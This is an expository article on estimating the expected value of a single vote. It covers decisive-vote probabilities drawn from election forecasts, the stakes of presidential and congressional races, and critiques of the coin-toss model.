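# The expected value of a vote: estimating the chance of deciding an election and what that chance is worth

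## The calculation and the size of the stakes

The expected value of a vote is an estimate of how much good one ballot does on average, across all the ways an election might go. It is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A single ballot nearly always leaves the result unchanged, so almost all of its expected value comes from the chance that it changes who wins. The expected value is therefore roughly the probability of changing the winner multiplied by the stakes, meaning how much better the world would be if the better candidate won, summed over everyone affected. Political scientists have argued about this product since the 1950s, mostly to explain why people vote at all. Effective altruists, who use evidence and arithmetic to work out how to do the most good, want to know whether voting is worth the time.

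In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs raised the puzzle that self-interested people seem to have no reason to vote. *Politics as Charity* (Shulman 2010), posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives the example of Jane, who loves imported cheese and would lose $20,000 if a tariff on the ballot passed. She has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of casting the deciding vote, so her expected benefit from voting is two cents, and voting takes her an hour. If everyone reasoned like Jane, hardly anyone would vote, yet tens of millions of people vote in big elections.

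Riker and Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, wrote the reasoning as a formula and added a term to it:

R = pB − C + D

R is the voter's net reward, p is the probability that the vote brings about the preferred result, B is what that result is worth to the voter, and C is the cost of voting. The new term, D, is the satisfaction of doing one's duty as a citizen, which the voter gets whoever wins. For Jane, pB is two cents, so whether she votes depends almost entirely on whether D exceeds C. This explains little, because anyone who votes must have had a large D and anyone who stays home a small one. The worry that adding D made voting rational only by turning rationality into a tautology also appears in a 2006 retrospective on the article.

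### Counting everyone's benefit

Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, kept the formula and changed what goes into B:

B = B_self + αN × B_soc

N is the number of people the election affects, and B_soc is the average benefit to each of them, as the voter sees it. The factor α is the weight the voter gives to a stranger's dollar compared with the voter's own. It is zero for a purely selfish person and below one for most others.

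The other step is to estimate p, which they take to be K/n, where n is the number of votes and K depends on how competitive the race is. They reason that elections in large places are about as close, in percentage terms, as elections in small ones. If the margin could fall anywhere within a band of a few percentage points, doubling the electorate doubles the number of possible margins in the band and halves the chance of any exact margin. For a close race they suggest K = 10. With 136 million voters, about the turnout of the 2016 presidential election, p is 1 in 13.6 million.

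When the two steps are combined, the selfish part of the expected benefit shrinks towards zero as n grows. The social part does not, because it contains the ratio N/n, the population divided by the number of voters, which is much the same in a town and in a country. In a race where each candidate is expected to get between 47 and 53 percent, the chance that one vote changes the winner is about 1/(0.12n). With a million voters, a person who stands to gain $10,000 therefore has an expected gain of 8 cents. If the better candidate is worth $10 to each citizen and a third of citizens vote, the total expected benefit to all citizens is $250, and it stays at $250 if the electorate is a hundred times larger. Someone who values a stranger's dollar at ten cents should count that as $25, and should vote if voting costs less than that.

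In the model, a fall in turnout also gives some abstainers a reason to vote, because a smaller n makes each vote more likely to decide the result. Edlin and colleagues calculated that the importance of an election could vary a hundredfold while turnout stayed between 20 and 80 percent. The same feedback exists if voters are purely selfish, but turnout in a large election then settles below 1 percent. Edlin and colleagues also think their model explains why more people vote in close races, because a higher p raises the expected benefit to others, whereas duty doesn't depend on how close the race is. They acknowledge that heavier campaigning and publicity in close races could produce the same pattern.

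In the Star Tribune's *Statistically speaking, does it make sense for you to vote?* (2018), Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, compares voting to holding a lottery ticket. If the preferred candidate would improve life for the average American by the equivalent of $100, the prize across 300 million Americans is $30 billion. In swing states (the states either candidate could plausibly win), the chance of deciding the election is 1 in 10 million, based on election forecasts, so the ticket is worth $3,000. An earlier version, *Yes, it is rational to vote* (Gelman, 2007), used $50 per person but printed the prize as $1.5 billion instead of $15 billion, an error that understated the value of a vote by a factor of ten.

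### Is anyone that altruistic?

The voter's own share of that $3,000 is a thousandth of a cent. The case for voting depends on caring about everyone else's share, and the philosopher Michael Huemer thinks nobody cares enough. He accepts the arithmetic for a pure altruist, but guesses that typical people value their own lives at least thousands of times more than a stranger's, and maybe millions or billions of times more. If α, the weight a voter gives a stranger's interests relative to their own, is 1 in 1,000, the $3,000 counts for $3; if α is 1 in a million, it counts for a third of a cent. For voting to be worthwhile to someone who would pay $20 to avoid the trip, α must be at least 1 in 150, which is far higher than Huemer's guess.

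Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, treats an act as rational if it serves the person's aims, whatever those are, and then asks what follows for a public-spirited voter. This avoids Huemer's objection about motives, which Barnett has also answered directly. Even if Huemer is right about motives, there is still a moral case for voting, since people can fail to act on a good reason. People can also be impartial some of the time. They usually support a policy because they believe it would be good for society, and someone who is fairly selfish most of the time can still give everyone's interests equal weight when voting.

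There is some evidence for this. In the 2001 British Election Study, which Edlin and colleagues cite, 25 percent of respondents thought political activity a good way to get benefits for themselves and their families, while 66 percent thought it a good way to get benefits for groups people care about, such as pensioners and the disabled. But as they admit, such findings bear on how people choose between candidates and do not directly show why people vote at all. Choosing generously requires no sacrifice once a person is in the booth, but getting there takes an hour of the voter's own time, so a low α would show in the decision to turn out. Huemer's objection therefore has some force against the formula as an account of why millions vote, but much less against it as advice, because anyone asking how to do good with an hour has already decided to count other people's interests.

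### What a decisive vote is worth

It is easy to be wrong by a factor of two when calculating the effect of "casting the deciding vote." A decisive vote either breaks a tie or creates one. Barnett imagines an election between Daisy and Donald, in which Daisy is the better candidate. If everyone else splits evenly, one more vote for Daisy makes her the winner. Without that vote there would have been a tie, and if a coin toss settles ties, she would have won half the time anyway. The vote therefore raises her chance of winning from one half to one. If Daisy instead trails by a single vote, one more vote for her creates a tie and raises her chance from zero to one half.

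Either way, casting a decisive vote rather than abstaining is worth half the stakes, B. If d is the probability of being decisive in this sense, the expected benefit is ½ × d × B.

Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan already include the half in p. In their example, the margin could lie anywhere within 6 percentage points of a tie, a band 0.12n votes wide. Moving one vote from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two, so the band contains about 0.06n possible margins, and the chance of an exact tie is 1/(0.06n). They use half of that, 1/(0.12n). Halving twice or not at all would give the wrong value. Gelman gets $3,000 by treating 1 in 10 million as the chance of changing the winner. If it were the chance of a tie, the ticket would be worth $1,500.

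The half also appears in Barnett's test of whether enough is at stake. If the chance of being decisive is at least one divided by the number of citizens, voting is worthwhile when the better candidate brings the average citizen more than twice what voting costs the voter. Many elections meet this condition easily. The US government collects about $10,000 per citizen each year, so a candidate who spent it 5 percent more efficiently would be worth $500 to each citizen. But if Daisy's policies would help rural voters and Donald's would help urban voters by the same amount, there may be almost nothing at stake overall, however fiercely the two sides disagree.

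### Wiblin's estimate

The best-known effective-altruist version of the calculation is Rob Wiblin's *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?*, an October 2020 article for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on doing good with their careers. Announcing the article in *How much does a vote matter?*, Wiblin (2020) called it the most comprehensive analysis so far from an effective altruist's point of view and a response to criticism of an earlier 80,000 Hours article.

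The calculation had several forerunners. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2008), in *Vote for Charity's Sake*, treated a presidential vote in Colorado or New Mexico as equivalent to giving $30,000 to $50,000 to others. If the chance of deciding the election is 1 in 10 million, that implies a benefit of at least $1,000 per American, ten times what Gelman assumed in the newspaper. Shulman had started from a guess by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel that the stakes of the 2008 election were $10 trillion. Schwitzgebel multiplied a 1 in 100 million chance by only $1 trillion, got $10,000, and called the calculation "incredibly problematic". Shulman disavowed the $10 trillion figure but kept the method. A 2012 LessWrong post, *Voting is like donating thousands of dollars to charity*, then produced values from $100 to more than $1 million, depending on the assumptions.

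Wiblin's article is a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that splits an unknown quantity into factors that can each be guessed to within an order of magnitude. It takes the chance of changing the result first and the stakes second, and then turns to the risk of backing the worse candidate and the effort of finding out who is better. Wiblin concludes that voting is worthwhile for an altruist on three conditions:

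1. Something important turns on the result, for example how a government spends very large sums or how a major military power treats other countries.
2. One of the candidates is much better than the other, and the voter can tell which.
3. The election is somewhat competitive, and the voter can vote in a competitive seat, district or state.

The third condition excludes many people, at times including Wiblin. According to the 2024 80,000 Hours newsletter *Does your vote matter?*, Wiblin did not think it important to vote in that year's UK election because the local seat was so safe.

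Wiblin introduces the probability with a small committee. If each of the four other members is equally likely to vote either way, Wiblin puts the chance of changing the outcome at about 19 percent. That is half the chance of a tie, which is 37.5 percent because 6 of the 16 ways the four can vote are ties. The article's other committee figures (14 percent with eight other voters, 10 percent with 16 and 7 percent with 32) are also half the chance of a tie. For a national election, Wiblin uses Gelman's forecasts and takes 1 in 10 million as the chance in a competitive state.

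Wiblin estimates that the US federal government will spend about $17.5 trillion over four years, which is $53,000 for each American or $129,000 for each vote cast in 2016. Multiplying the $17.5 trillion by a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election gives $1.75 million per swing-state vote.

### How much of the budget is really at stake

That $1.75 million is the amount of spending over which the voter has, in expectation, some influence, not a benefit to anyone. Pension payments will be much the same whoever wins, and moving a dollar from one programme to another does good only if the second programme makes better use of it. A commenter on the post *Voting is like donating thousands of dollars to charity* objected to its title for this reason, saying that voting looked less like giving $100 to an effective charity than like moving $100 from an ineffective government agency to an effective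 one, which the commenter could barely be bothered to do.

If one candidate would spend the whole budget 5 percent better than the other, the $1.75 million becomes $87,500. The 5 percent is Barnett's illustration, and nobody has measured it. The 2012 post used a similar figure. It put the gap between Barack Obama's and Mitt Romney's budgets at $7 trillion and counted a tenth of that as valuable, which is about 6 percent of a four-year budget of $12 trillion. Gelman's $30 billion, by contrast, is less than 0.2 percent of $17.5 trillion. The $3,000 and $87,500 estimates use the same probability and differ only in how much better they assume one president is than another.

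Existing law also fixes much of the budget, whoever wins. The 2024 newsletter from 80,000 Hours therefore used a smaller base, the $6.4 trillion of discretionary spending over four years, which Congress sets year by year. That gives $640,000 per vote, a cut of nearly two-thirds, or $32,000 if the money is spent 5 percent better. The president also shares control of the budget with the House and the Senate. For simplicity, Wiblin's article treats all three as if voters chose them at once every four years, as a footnote explains. Someone who can swing only the presidency should be credited with only part of the money.

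Wiblin replies that although rigid budgets make spending harder to change, a change that does get through will probably last. A shift of 0.5 percent of spending that survives for 20 years moves as much money as a shift of 2.5 percent that lasts for one presidential term. This is a fair reason not to lower the 5 percent too far, but it can't restore the $1.75 million, which would require the whole budget to be open to change.

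Wiblin uses foreign aid to show that a vote can matter even if the budget is not very flexible. If one party would spend 0.5 percent of GDP on aid and the other 0.3 percent, the difference over four years is about $178 billion, and a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election shifts an expected $17,800 into aid. The value of moving this money depends on what the aid achieves and on what the government would otherwise have done with it.

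### Effects outside the budget

Governments also make war and peace, set trade and immigration rules, manage recessions, regulate workplaces and products, and decide who may marry. Some try to entrench themselves by harassing opponents or making it harder to vote. Wiblin thinks these things could easily matter more than spending, and uses nuclear war as an example. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war over four years is 1 in 500 under one candidate and 1 in 1,000 under the other, that a full nuclear war would kill 80 percent of Americans, and that each American would pay $1 million to avoid dying in it. The safer candidate is then worth about $260 billion, and a vote with a 1 in 10 million chance of changing the winner is worth about $25,000.

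Some of these inputs are conservative. Wiblin notes that the US government spends about $7 million to save a life. At that price the vote would be worth about $185,000, still without counting foreigners or future generations. The argument depends most on the gap between the candidates, which is the input with the least evidence behind it. Wiblin says that nuclear security specialists might give either probability if asked how likely a war is. But a twofold disagreement among specialists about the overall risk is not evidence that one candidate is twice as dangerous as another. If the true gap is 1 in 10,000, the vote is worth about $2,600.

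The estimates look like this side by side, all at 1 in 10 million:

| Assumption | Total | Per vote | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 better off per American | $30 billion | $3,000 | Benefit |
| Aid of 0.5% rather than 0.3% of GDP | $178 billion | $17,800 | Money moved |
| Risk of nuclear war halved from 1 in 500 | About $260 billion | About $25,000 | Benefit |
| Discretionary budget spent 5% better | $320 billion | $32,000 | Benefit |
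| Whole budget spent 5% better | $875 billion | $87,500 | Benefit |
| Discretionary budget | $6.4 trillion | $640,000 | Money influenced |
| Whole budget | $17.5 trillion | $1.75 million | Money influenced |

Only the rows that measure a benefit can be compared with the cost of an hour. They range from $3,000 to $87,500, so an altruist in a swing state who accepts even the lowest estimate has a good reason to vote.

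Wiblin's historical example shows how large the effects of one presidency can be, and how hard they are to add up. George W. Bush chose to invade Iraq, starting a war that led to hundreds of thousands of civilian deaths and cost trillions of dollars. He also started PEPFAR, a programme that pays for HIV drugs in poor countries. Wiblin thinks PEPFAR likely prevented several million deaths and probably would not have happened under another president. Hardly anyone voting in 2000 could have anticipated either decision. An estimate of the stakes made before an election can include only the differences a voter has some grounds to expect, which may be much smaller than those historians find later.

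The stakes also vary from one election to the next. Wiblin expects the gap between candidates to be small where voting is compulsory and party professionals choose the candidates, since parties then tend to cluster near the political center. The gap tends to be wider where turnout is low, where only the most motivated people vote in primaries, and where few checks restrain the executive.

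## Estimating the chance of a decisive vote from election forecasts

No US presidential election has come down to a single vote, so the 1 in 10 million chance used in these calculations can't be estimated by counting past ties. That method could work for very small elections. *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that recounts after the November 2026 elections showed that four incoming members of the New Hampshire House of Representatives had won by one vote.

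In somewhat larger elections, the chance of a tie can be estimated from the number of close results. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, counted 20,597 elections to the US House of Representatives between 1900 and 1992. The margin was under 10 votes in 6 of them, under 100 in 49, under 500 in 293 and under 1,000 in 585. These counts grow almost in proportion to the margin, so a race that ends within 1,000 votes seems about as likely to end 3 votes apart as 700. Margins of under 1,000 votes in either direction cover about 2,000 possible results. Dividing 585 by 2,000 and then by 20,597 gives a chance of about 1 in 70,000 that one vote changes the winner of a randomly chosen House race. This figure already allows for ties being broken by a coin toss.

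In *How to think about extremely unlikely events*, Morris, Heidemanns and Gelman call such near misses "precursor events" and explain when they stop being helpful. A month before the 2020 election, they forecast that Donald Trump would get 33 percent of the vote in California. They could put a reasonable probability on 35 percent, but could only speculate about how he might get from there to 50 percent. The chance of a tie in an evenly divided state is much easier to estimate, because a tie lies in the middle of the plausible results and has near misses on both sides.

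There are too few presidential elections, and they differ too much from one another, to estimate the chance of a decisive vote just by counting how many past ones were close. A forecast of the next election also contains information about that chance, provided it includes a realistic estimate of how wrong it might be.

### Reading a tie off a forecast

Gelman, King and Boscardin forecast the Democratic share of the 1992 vote in each state from data including polls taken two months before the election, the president's approval rating, economic growth and the state's past votes. They split the forecast's possible error into national, regional and state-specific parts. They estimated from elections between 1948 and 1988 that these errors were typically 2.5, 2.5 and 3.5 percentage points, with a larger regional error in the South. Outside the South, the three errors combine to a standard deviation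 of about 5 points.

The forecast for a state is then a bell curve over possible vote shares. Its height at exactly 50 percent, divided by the number of voters, is the chance of a tie:

P(tie) ≈ 1/(√(2π) × σ × n) × exp(−(μ − 0.5)²/(2σ²))

Here μ is the forecast share, σ is its standard deviation and n is the number of voters. In a state with 2 million voters and a forecast share of 50 percent with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 250,000.

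A tie in one state matters only if that state's electoral votes decide the presidency. There are 538 electoral votes, and nearly every state gives all of its votes to the candidate who wins there. Gelman, King and Boscardin therefore estimated how the other states would have voted if a given state had tied. They added the imagined tie to the data, fitted the model again and simulated the other states' results 1,250 times. Utah is strongly Republican, so a tie there would almost certainly mean that the Democrat was winning easily elsewhere and that Utah's electoral votes would not change the outcome.

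In 1992, the estimated chance that one vote would make or break a tie was about 1 in 10 million for most states and 1 in 3.5 million for Vermont. The chance of changing the winner was half as large, or about 1 in 20 million for most states and 1 in 7 million for Vermont.

A state's size affected the chance of a decisive vote less than earlier theorists had expected. Doubling the number of voters halves the chance of a tie in the state, but it also roughly doubles the state's electoral votes and so the chance that they decide the presidency. The smallest states have a slight advantage because every state gets at least three electoral votes. The closeness of the election mattered far more than state size. In the landslides of 1964, 1972 and 1984, the chance of a decisive vote was on the order of 1 in hundreds of millions in every state. Gelman and colleagues trust that pattern more than the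 exact figures, which depend on the far edges of the bell curve.

They also made a cruder estimate from past results. In their data, 18 percent of state results fell between 48 and 52 percent, and in 2 of 11 presidential elections a switch of 50 electoral votes would have changed the winner. For a state with 10 electoral votes and 2 million voters, this gives a 1 in 25 million chance of making or breaking a decisive tie. As expected, this is lower than the estimate for a close year, because it averages over close elections and landslides.

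### The 2008 calculation, step by step

The 1 in 10 million that Wiblin and others use comes from a later forecast. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used state polls as they stood on 24 October 2008, less than two weeks before Barack Obama beat John McCain. Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, supplied the forecasts. The calculation has four steps:

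1. Simulate the election 10,000 times. Each simulation contains a margin for every state and the District of Columbia, and the errors are correlated, so that a candidate who beats the polls in one state tends to beat them in others. Multiply each percentage margin by the expected turnout to get a margin in votes.
2. For a state with E electoral votes, find the share of simulations in which the other states leave the candidates fewer than E electoral votes apart. In those simulations, whoever wins the state wins the presidency. Simulations with a gap of exactly E count half, because the state could then only create or prevent a tie in the Electoral College.
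3. Within those simulations, take the average and the standard deviation of the state's margin in votes. Draw a smooth curve with that centre and spread, and read off its height at zero.
4. Multiply the results of steps 2 and 3.

The third step is needed because state margins can run to hundreds of thousands of votes, so even 10,000 simulations will probably contain no exact tie in the state of interest. The simulations still show how often the margin falls near zero, and the curve spreads that probability over individual votes. Since the curve measures probability per vote of margin, its height already includes the factor of one half for ties settled by coin toss.

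Gelman, Silver and Edlin used a t distribution with four degrees of freedom instead of a bell curve. The two curves are similar, but the t distribution has fatter tails, which makes large shocks more likely. The chance of a decisive vote barely changed in Ohio, from 1 in 29 million to 1 in 32 million, but in Utah it rose from about 1 in a quadrillion to 1 in 5 billion. The choice of curve therefore has little effect on estimates for competitive states but largely determines those for safe states.

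New Mexico's electoral votes had a 1.2 percent chance of deciding the presidency. If they did, 1,000 extra votes had a 1.3 percent chance of flipping the state, so a single vote had a chance of about 1 in 77,000. Multiplying the two chances gives a single New Mexico vote about a 1 in 6 million chance of deciding the election. California's 55 electoral votes had an 18 percent chance of being decisive, but the chance of a tie in the state in that event was only 1 in 100 million, so a single vote there had about a 1 in 560 million chance of deciding the election.

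Gelman and colleagues estimated that a vote had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the states where the chance was highest. The average across all American voters was 1 in 60 million. The forecasts behind these estimates were within 1 percentage point of the result in 22 states and within 3 points in 39.

### An illustration: Pennsylvania in 2024

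The same calculation fits on the back of an envelope. Pennsylvania was the state most likely to decide the 2024 election between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, and the final polling average from the forecasting site 538 had Harris ahead there by 0.2 points. Suppose that 7 million people vote, the polls are level, and the margin has a standard deviation of 5 points, or 350,000 votes. The chance that one vote changes the state's winner is

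1/(0.05 × 7,000,000 × 2.507) ≈ 1 in 877,000

where 2.507 is √(2π), from the formula for the bell curve. If the winner needs Pennsylvania in 30 percent of the cases where it is that close, the chance of changing the president is about 1 in 2.9 million.

The polls need not be level. A candidate with a 5-point lead is one standard deviation ahead, and the bell curve at one standard deviation from its centre still has 61 percent of its full height. With the 30 percent unchanged, the chance falls only to 1 in 4.8 million. Larger leads reduce it much faster, and the choice of curve starts to matter:

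| Lead in the polls | Chance of a tie compared with a level race, bell curve | Same, t distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 100% | 100% |
| 5 points | 61% | 57% |
| 10 points | 14% | 18% |
| 20 points | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| 30 points | 0.0000015% | 0.3% |

A voter in a state with a 5-point lead can treat the race as competitive. In a state with a 30-point lead, a tie is so unlikely that a single vote has only a tiny chance of deciding the election. That chance is usually smaller still because a tie in such a state would normally come with a landslide elsewhere, so the state would not affect who wins.

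Better polling can raise or lower the chance of a decisive vote. If the forecast's standard deviation fell from 5 points to 2.5, the chance would double in a level race. With a 5-point lead, it would fall by more than half, because a tie would then require an error of two standard deviations instead of one.

### Neyman's estimate for 2024

Eric Neyman reached a similar figure for Pennsylvania without estimating the chance of a tie. He used numbers that Silver had published while arguing that Harris should choose Pennsylvania's governor as her running mate. Harris won 47.7 percent of Silver's 40,000 simulations, and 49.6 percent when Silver moved Pennsylvania 1 point towards her and left every other state unchanged. One point was about 68,000 votes, so that many extra votes raised her chance of winning by about 2 percentage points, or 1 in 3.4 million per vote.

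Neyman's breakdown of the 2 percent shows why the factors can't be estimated separately. Trump had a 7.5 percent chance of winning Pennsylvania by less than a point, and a 9 percent chance of winning the Electoral College so narrowly that losing Pennsylvania would cost him the presidency. A close result in Pennsylvania usually goes with a close result nationally, so given a narrow Trump win there, the chance that he needed the state was 25 to 30 percent. Multiplying this by 7.5 percent gives about 2 percent. Using the 9 percent figure instead would give 0.7 percent and put the chance of a decisive vote at 1 in 10 million.

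Neyman was mainly arguing against a much higher estimate, that a swing-state vote had a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the next election. Some people had concluded this because Trump would have won in 2020 with about 43,000 more votes, correctly divided between Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin, and three of the previous six elections had been about that close. Neyman thought the run of narrow results was partly luck and put the chance of another at 20 to 25 percent. More importantly, nobody knows beforehand where the votes will matter. In August 2016, FiveThirtyEight's index of voter power pointed to New Mexico, Nevada and New Hampshire, but Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin decided the election.

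As a rough calculation, if the margin in the decisive state is certain to be under 100,000 votes, there are about 200,000 possible margins, so a vote there has a 1 in 200,000 chance of changing the winner. Multiplying this by a 25 percent chance that the election is that close and a 30 percent chance that Pennsylvania is the decisive state gives a Pennsylvania vote a 1 in 2.7 million chance of deciding the election.

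The 43,000-vote figure is also misleading because a shift in votes wouldn't be confined to three states. Gelman's *Switch 500,000 (not 45,000) votes...* (2022) instead uses a uniform national swing, under which about half a million people would have had to change sides.

A week before the 2024 election, Neyman redid the estimate and got about 1 in 1 million. The race was still close, and Pennsylvania was still the most likely tipping-point state, meaning the state that gives the winner a majority when states are ranked by the winner's margin. A reader of his analysis independently got 1 in 874,000, using a standard deviation of about 120,000 votes, or 1.7 points, for the margin. That is about a third of the 5 points in the illustration above, and would be reasonable only if the polls were unusually reliable. Trump won Pennsylvania by a little under 2 points, which is compatible with either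 standard deviation. One result isn't enough to determine how wide the curve should have been, so 1 in 1 million is better treated as the optimistic end of the range than as a correction to 1 in 3 million.

### Why the estimates differ between elections

The table gives each estimate as the chance of changing the winner, with the 1992 figures halved to match the rest.

| Election | Voter | Chance |
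|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Most states | 1 in 20 million |
| 1992 | Vermont | 1 in 7 million |
| 2008 | New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire, Colorado | 1 in 10 million |
| 2008 | Average American voter | 1 in 60 million |
| 2016 | New Hampshire, Colorado | 1 in 1 million |
| 2016 | Pennsylvania, Wisconsin, Nevada | 1 in 2 million |
| 2020 | Competitive state (Wiblin's figure) | 1 in 10 million |
| 2024 | Pennsylvania, late summer | 1 in 3.4 million |
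| 2024 | Average American voter, late summer | 1 in 28 million |
| 2024 | Pennsylvania, a week before | 1 in 1 million |

The 2016 figures come from Pierre-Antoine Kremp's open-source forecast. He and Gelman applied the 2008 method to it on the eve of the election.

Much of the variation comes from how close the election looked beforehand. Obama was well ahead in 2008, so the Electoral College was unlikely to depend on any one small state. In 2020, Trump trailed by 8 points in the national polls a month before the vote, as Morris and colleagues noted. The result was much closer, but someone deciding whether to vote can only use the forecast. In the extreme case, the 2000 election, George W. Bush won by 537 votes in Florida. Nobody could have known in advance that the margin would be so small, so it doesn't mean that a Florida voter had a 1 in 537 chance of deciding the election.

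The estimated chance also depends on the forecast's precision. The 1992 model had a standard deviation of about 5 points in the Democratic share, or about 10 points in the margin. The Pennsylvania illustration uses 5 points in the margin, and this difference alone doubles the estimated chance in a state where the forecast is tied. Some of the apparent rise since 1992 therefore reflects later forecasts and more polls, not a change in the power of a vote.

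A separate calculation supports estimates of 1 in a few million for recent elections. Geruso and Spears (2020), in *The Risk of Narrow, Disputable Results in the U.S. Electoral College*, used several forecasting models to estimate how often a few votes in one state would decide the presidency. The chance was a little under 1 in 1,000 for a margin of 150 votes or fewer, and more than 1 in 40 for 7,500 or fewer. Dividing each chance by the number of possible margins in both directions gives a chance per vote, summed over all states, of between 1 in 300,000 and 1 in 600,000. If that total were split equally among seven swing states, a vote in any one of them would have a chance of between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 4 million.

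### Control of Congress

The two-factor method also works for the House of Representatives, with districts in place of states and a 218-seat majority in place of the Electoral College. In November 2026, the Democrat Jake Johnson won Minnesota's 1st District by 317 votes after a recount (Nir and Singer, *Morning Digest*, 2026). About 325,000 people voted (Inquisitr, *Jake Johnson defeats Brad Finstad, giving Democrats 260 House seats, AP projects*, 2026). In a district of that size with tied polls and a 5-point standard deviation in the margin, one vote has about a 1 in 41,000 chance of changing who wins the seat.

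Changing who controls the House is much less likely. In August, FiftyPlusOne's *Election forecast* (2026) gave Democrats an 85 percent chance of a majority and a median of 230 seats. A bell curve that fits both numbers has a standard deviation of about 12 seats, which implies about a 2 percent chance that the other 434 districts leave Democrats exactly one seat short. Multiplying this by the 1 in 41,000 chance that a vote decides the remaining district gives about 1 in 2 million, roughly the same as for a swing-state vote for president.

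That figure treats the two factors as independent, so it is too low for a district likely to tie when the House is close. It is too high for Minnesota's 1st, because if a Democrat could win there, many other Democrats were likely to win too. Johnson's seat was the party's 260th. FiftyPlusOne's forecast had given a range of 211 to 253 seats, so the curve for House seats may also have been too narrow.

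## Disputes over the probability: coin-toss models, lower bounds and recounts

Forecasts put a swing-state voter's chance of changing who becomes president between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 20 million. In *The Ethics of Voting* (2011), the philosopher Jason Brennan used a different method and got an expected value too small for any altruist to care about. He imagined a candidate whose victory would be worth $33 billion to the common good. He assumed 122,293,322 voters, as in the 2004 presidential election, each with a 50.5 percent chance of backing her. The expected value of a vote for her came to $4.77 × 10^-2650.

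### The coin-toss model

Brennan's figure comes from the coin-toss model, which treats each vote as an independent toss of a coin with a known bias. He took the formula from a 1993 book by Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky, as he explained in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *On the Probability of Being Decisive* (2012). If n people vote and each has probability p of backing the better candidate, the chance of an exact tie is approximately

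P(tie) ≈ √(2/(πn)) × (4p(1 − p))^(n/2)

The first factor is the chance of a tie when the coin is fair. For Brennan's electorate it is about 1 in 14,000. The second factor equals 1 when p is exactly one half. At 50.5 percent, 4p(1 − p) is 0.9999, which looks harmless, but raising it to the power of 61 million gives about 10^-2656. The chance of a tie is then 1.4 × 10^-2660, and multiplying that by $33 billion gives Brennan's result. (He did not halve it to allow for a coin toss after a tie, which hardly matters here.)

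Barnett points out that the same model would make a vote worth over $1 million if the voters were split exactly 50–50. The result is so sensitive to the split because the average of many independent tosses barely varies. With 122 million voters, the standard deviation of the candidate's share is about 0.0045 percentage points, so a tie, which is half a percentage point from the expected result, is about 110 standard deviations away.

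The model therefore also implies that upsets almost never happen. In Brennan's example, the trailing candidate's chance of winning or tying is below 8.84 × 10^-2653, which is about the chance of winning a one-in-a-million lottery 442 times in a row. Even with 500,000 voters, the trailing candidate's chance is less than one in a trillion. Yet forecasters would call a race polling at 50.5 to 49.5 a toss-up.

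Real voters aren't independent, because a recession or a scandal moves millions of them in the same direction. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-toss model's prediction that percentage margins shrink in proportion to the square root of the electorate. Under this model, an election with a million voters should typically have a margin of about 0.1 percentage points (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002, *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*). In American and European elections, margins hardly shrank with size. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi then took presidential votes by congressional district, removed the national swing and shuffled the districts at random into imaginary states. The square-root rule fitted this artificial data almost perfectly, which shows that the model fails because real voters share swings.

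This problem can be fixed by treating p as unknown. If f describes how likely each value of p is, the chance of a tie is approximately f(½)/n. Mulligan and Hunter (2001) use this result to interpret election data in *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*. Suppose p is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60 percent. Then f(½) is 5, the chance of a tie in Brennan's electorate is about 1 in 24 million, and a vote is worth about $675. Moving the middle of that range from 50 to 50.5 percent doesn't change these figures, so the model no longer values a vote at millions of dollars in one case and almost nothing in the other.

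In 2012, Gelman called Brennan's figure "innumerate" in Washington Monthly. In a passage quoted by Philosophy Etc (2016), he checked the figure by using the record of close congressional elections to estimate the chance of a tie in one of them at about 1 in 80,000. A presidential electorate is roughly a thousand times larger, which can't turn 1 in 80,000 into 1 in 10^2660. Brennan replied on Bleeding Heart Libertarians that most published work used the coin-toss model and that Gelman had not shown where it went wrong. After Barnett showed where it did, Brennan accepted in 200 Proof Liberals' *The Probability of Being Decisive and the Ethics of Voting* (2020) that the model's estimates had to be too low.

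### Votes in smaller countries

Wiblin's article for 80,000 Hours still uses the fair-coin model, in which the chance of a tie is proportional to 1/√n, to compare countries. Australia has a tenth as many voters as the United States and the UK has a fifth, so Wiblin concludes that a vote in either country is 2 to 3 times more likely to flip a close election. A footnote derives this range from the square roots of 10 and 5, which are about 3.2 and 2.2.

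If the chance is instead proportional to 1/n, votes in Australia and the UK are about 10 and 5 times more likely to decide the result than votes in the US. Gelman and colleagues' data fit a chance proportional to about n^-0.9, which would make the ratios 8 and 4. The choice of rule also affects how much a vote is worth. If the stakes per person are the same everywhere, the total stakes in the UK are about a fifth of those in the US. Under the 1/n rule, the higher chance offsets the lower stakes and a British vote is worth the same as an American one, but under Wiblin's rule it would be worth less than half as much.

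### Ord's lower bound

In *Casting the Decisive Vote* (2023), the philosopher Toby Ord derived a lower bound on the chance of a tie without using a polling model. He calculated it from the number of other voters, n, and the underdog's chance of winning, p_u, assuming only that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak (is unimodal).

A single peak can't lie on both sides of 50 percent. On the side without it, results become more likely, or at least no less likely, as they approach a tie. That side contains all the results in which one particular candidate wins, so its total probability is at least p_u. There are n/2 results on that side, and a tie is at least as likely as the average one. Therefore

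P(tie) ≥ p_u ÷ (n/2) = 2p_u/n

The minimum chance of a decisive vote is 1/n in an even race, 1/(5n) if the underdog has a 10 percent chance of winning, and 1/(50n) if the underdog has a 1 percent chance. The chance of changing the winner by voting instead of staying home is half as large.

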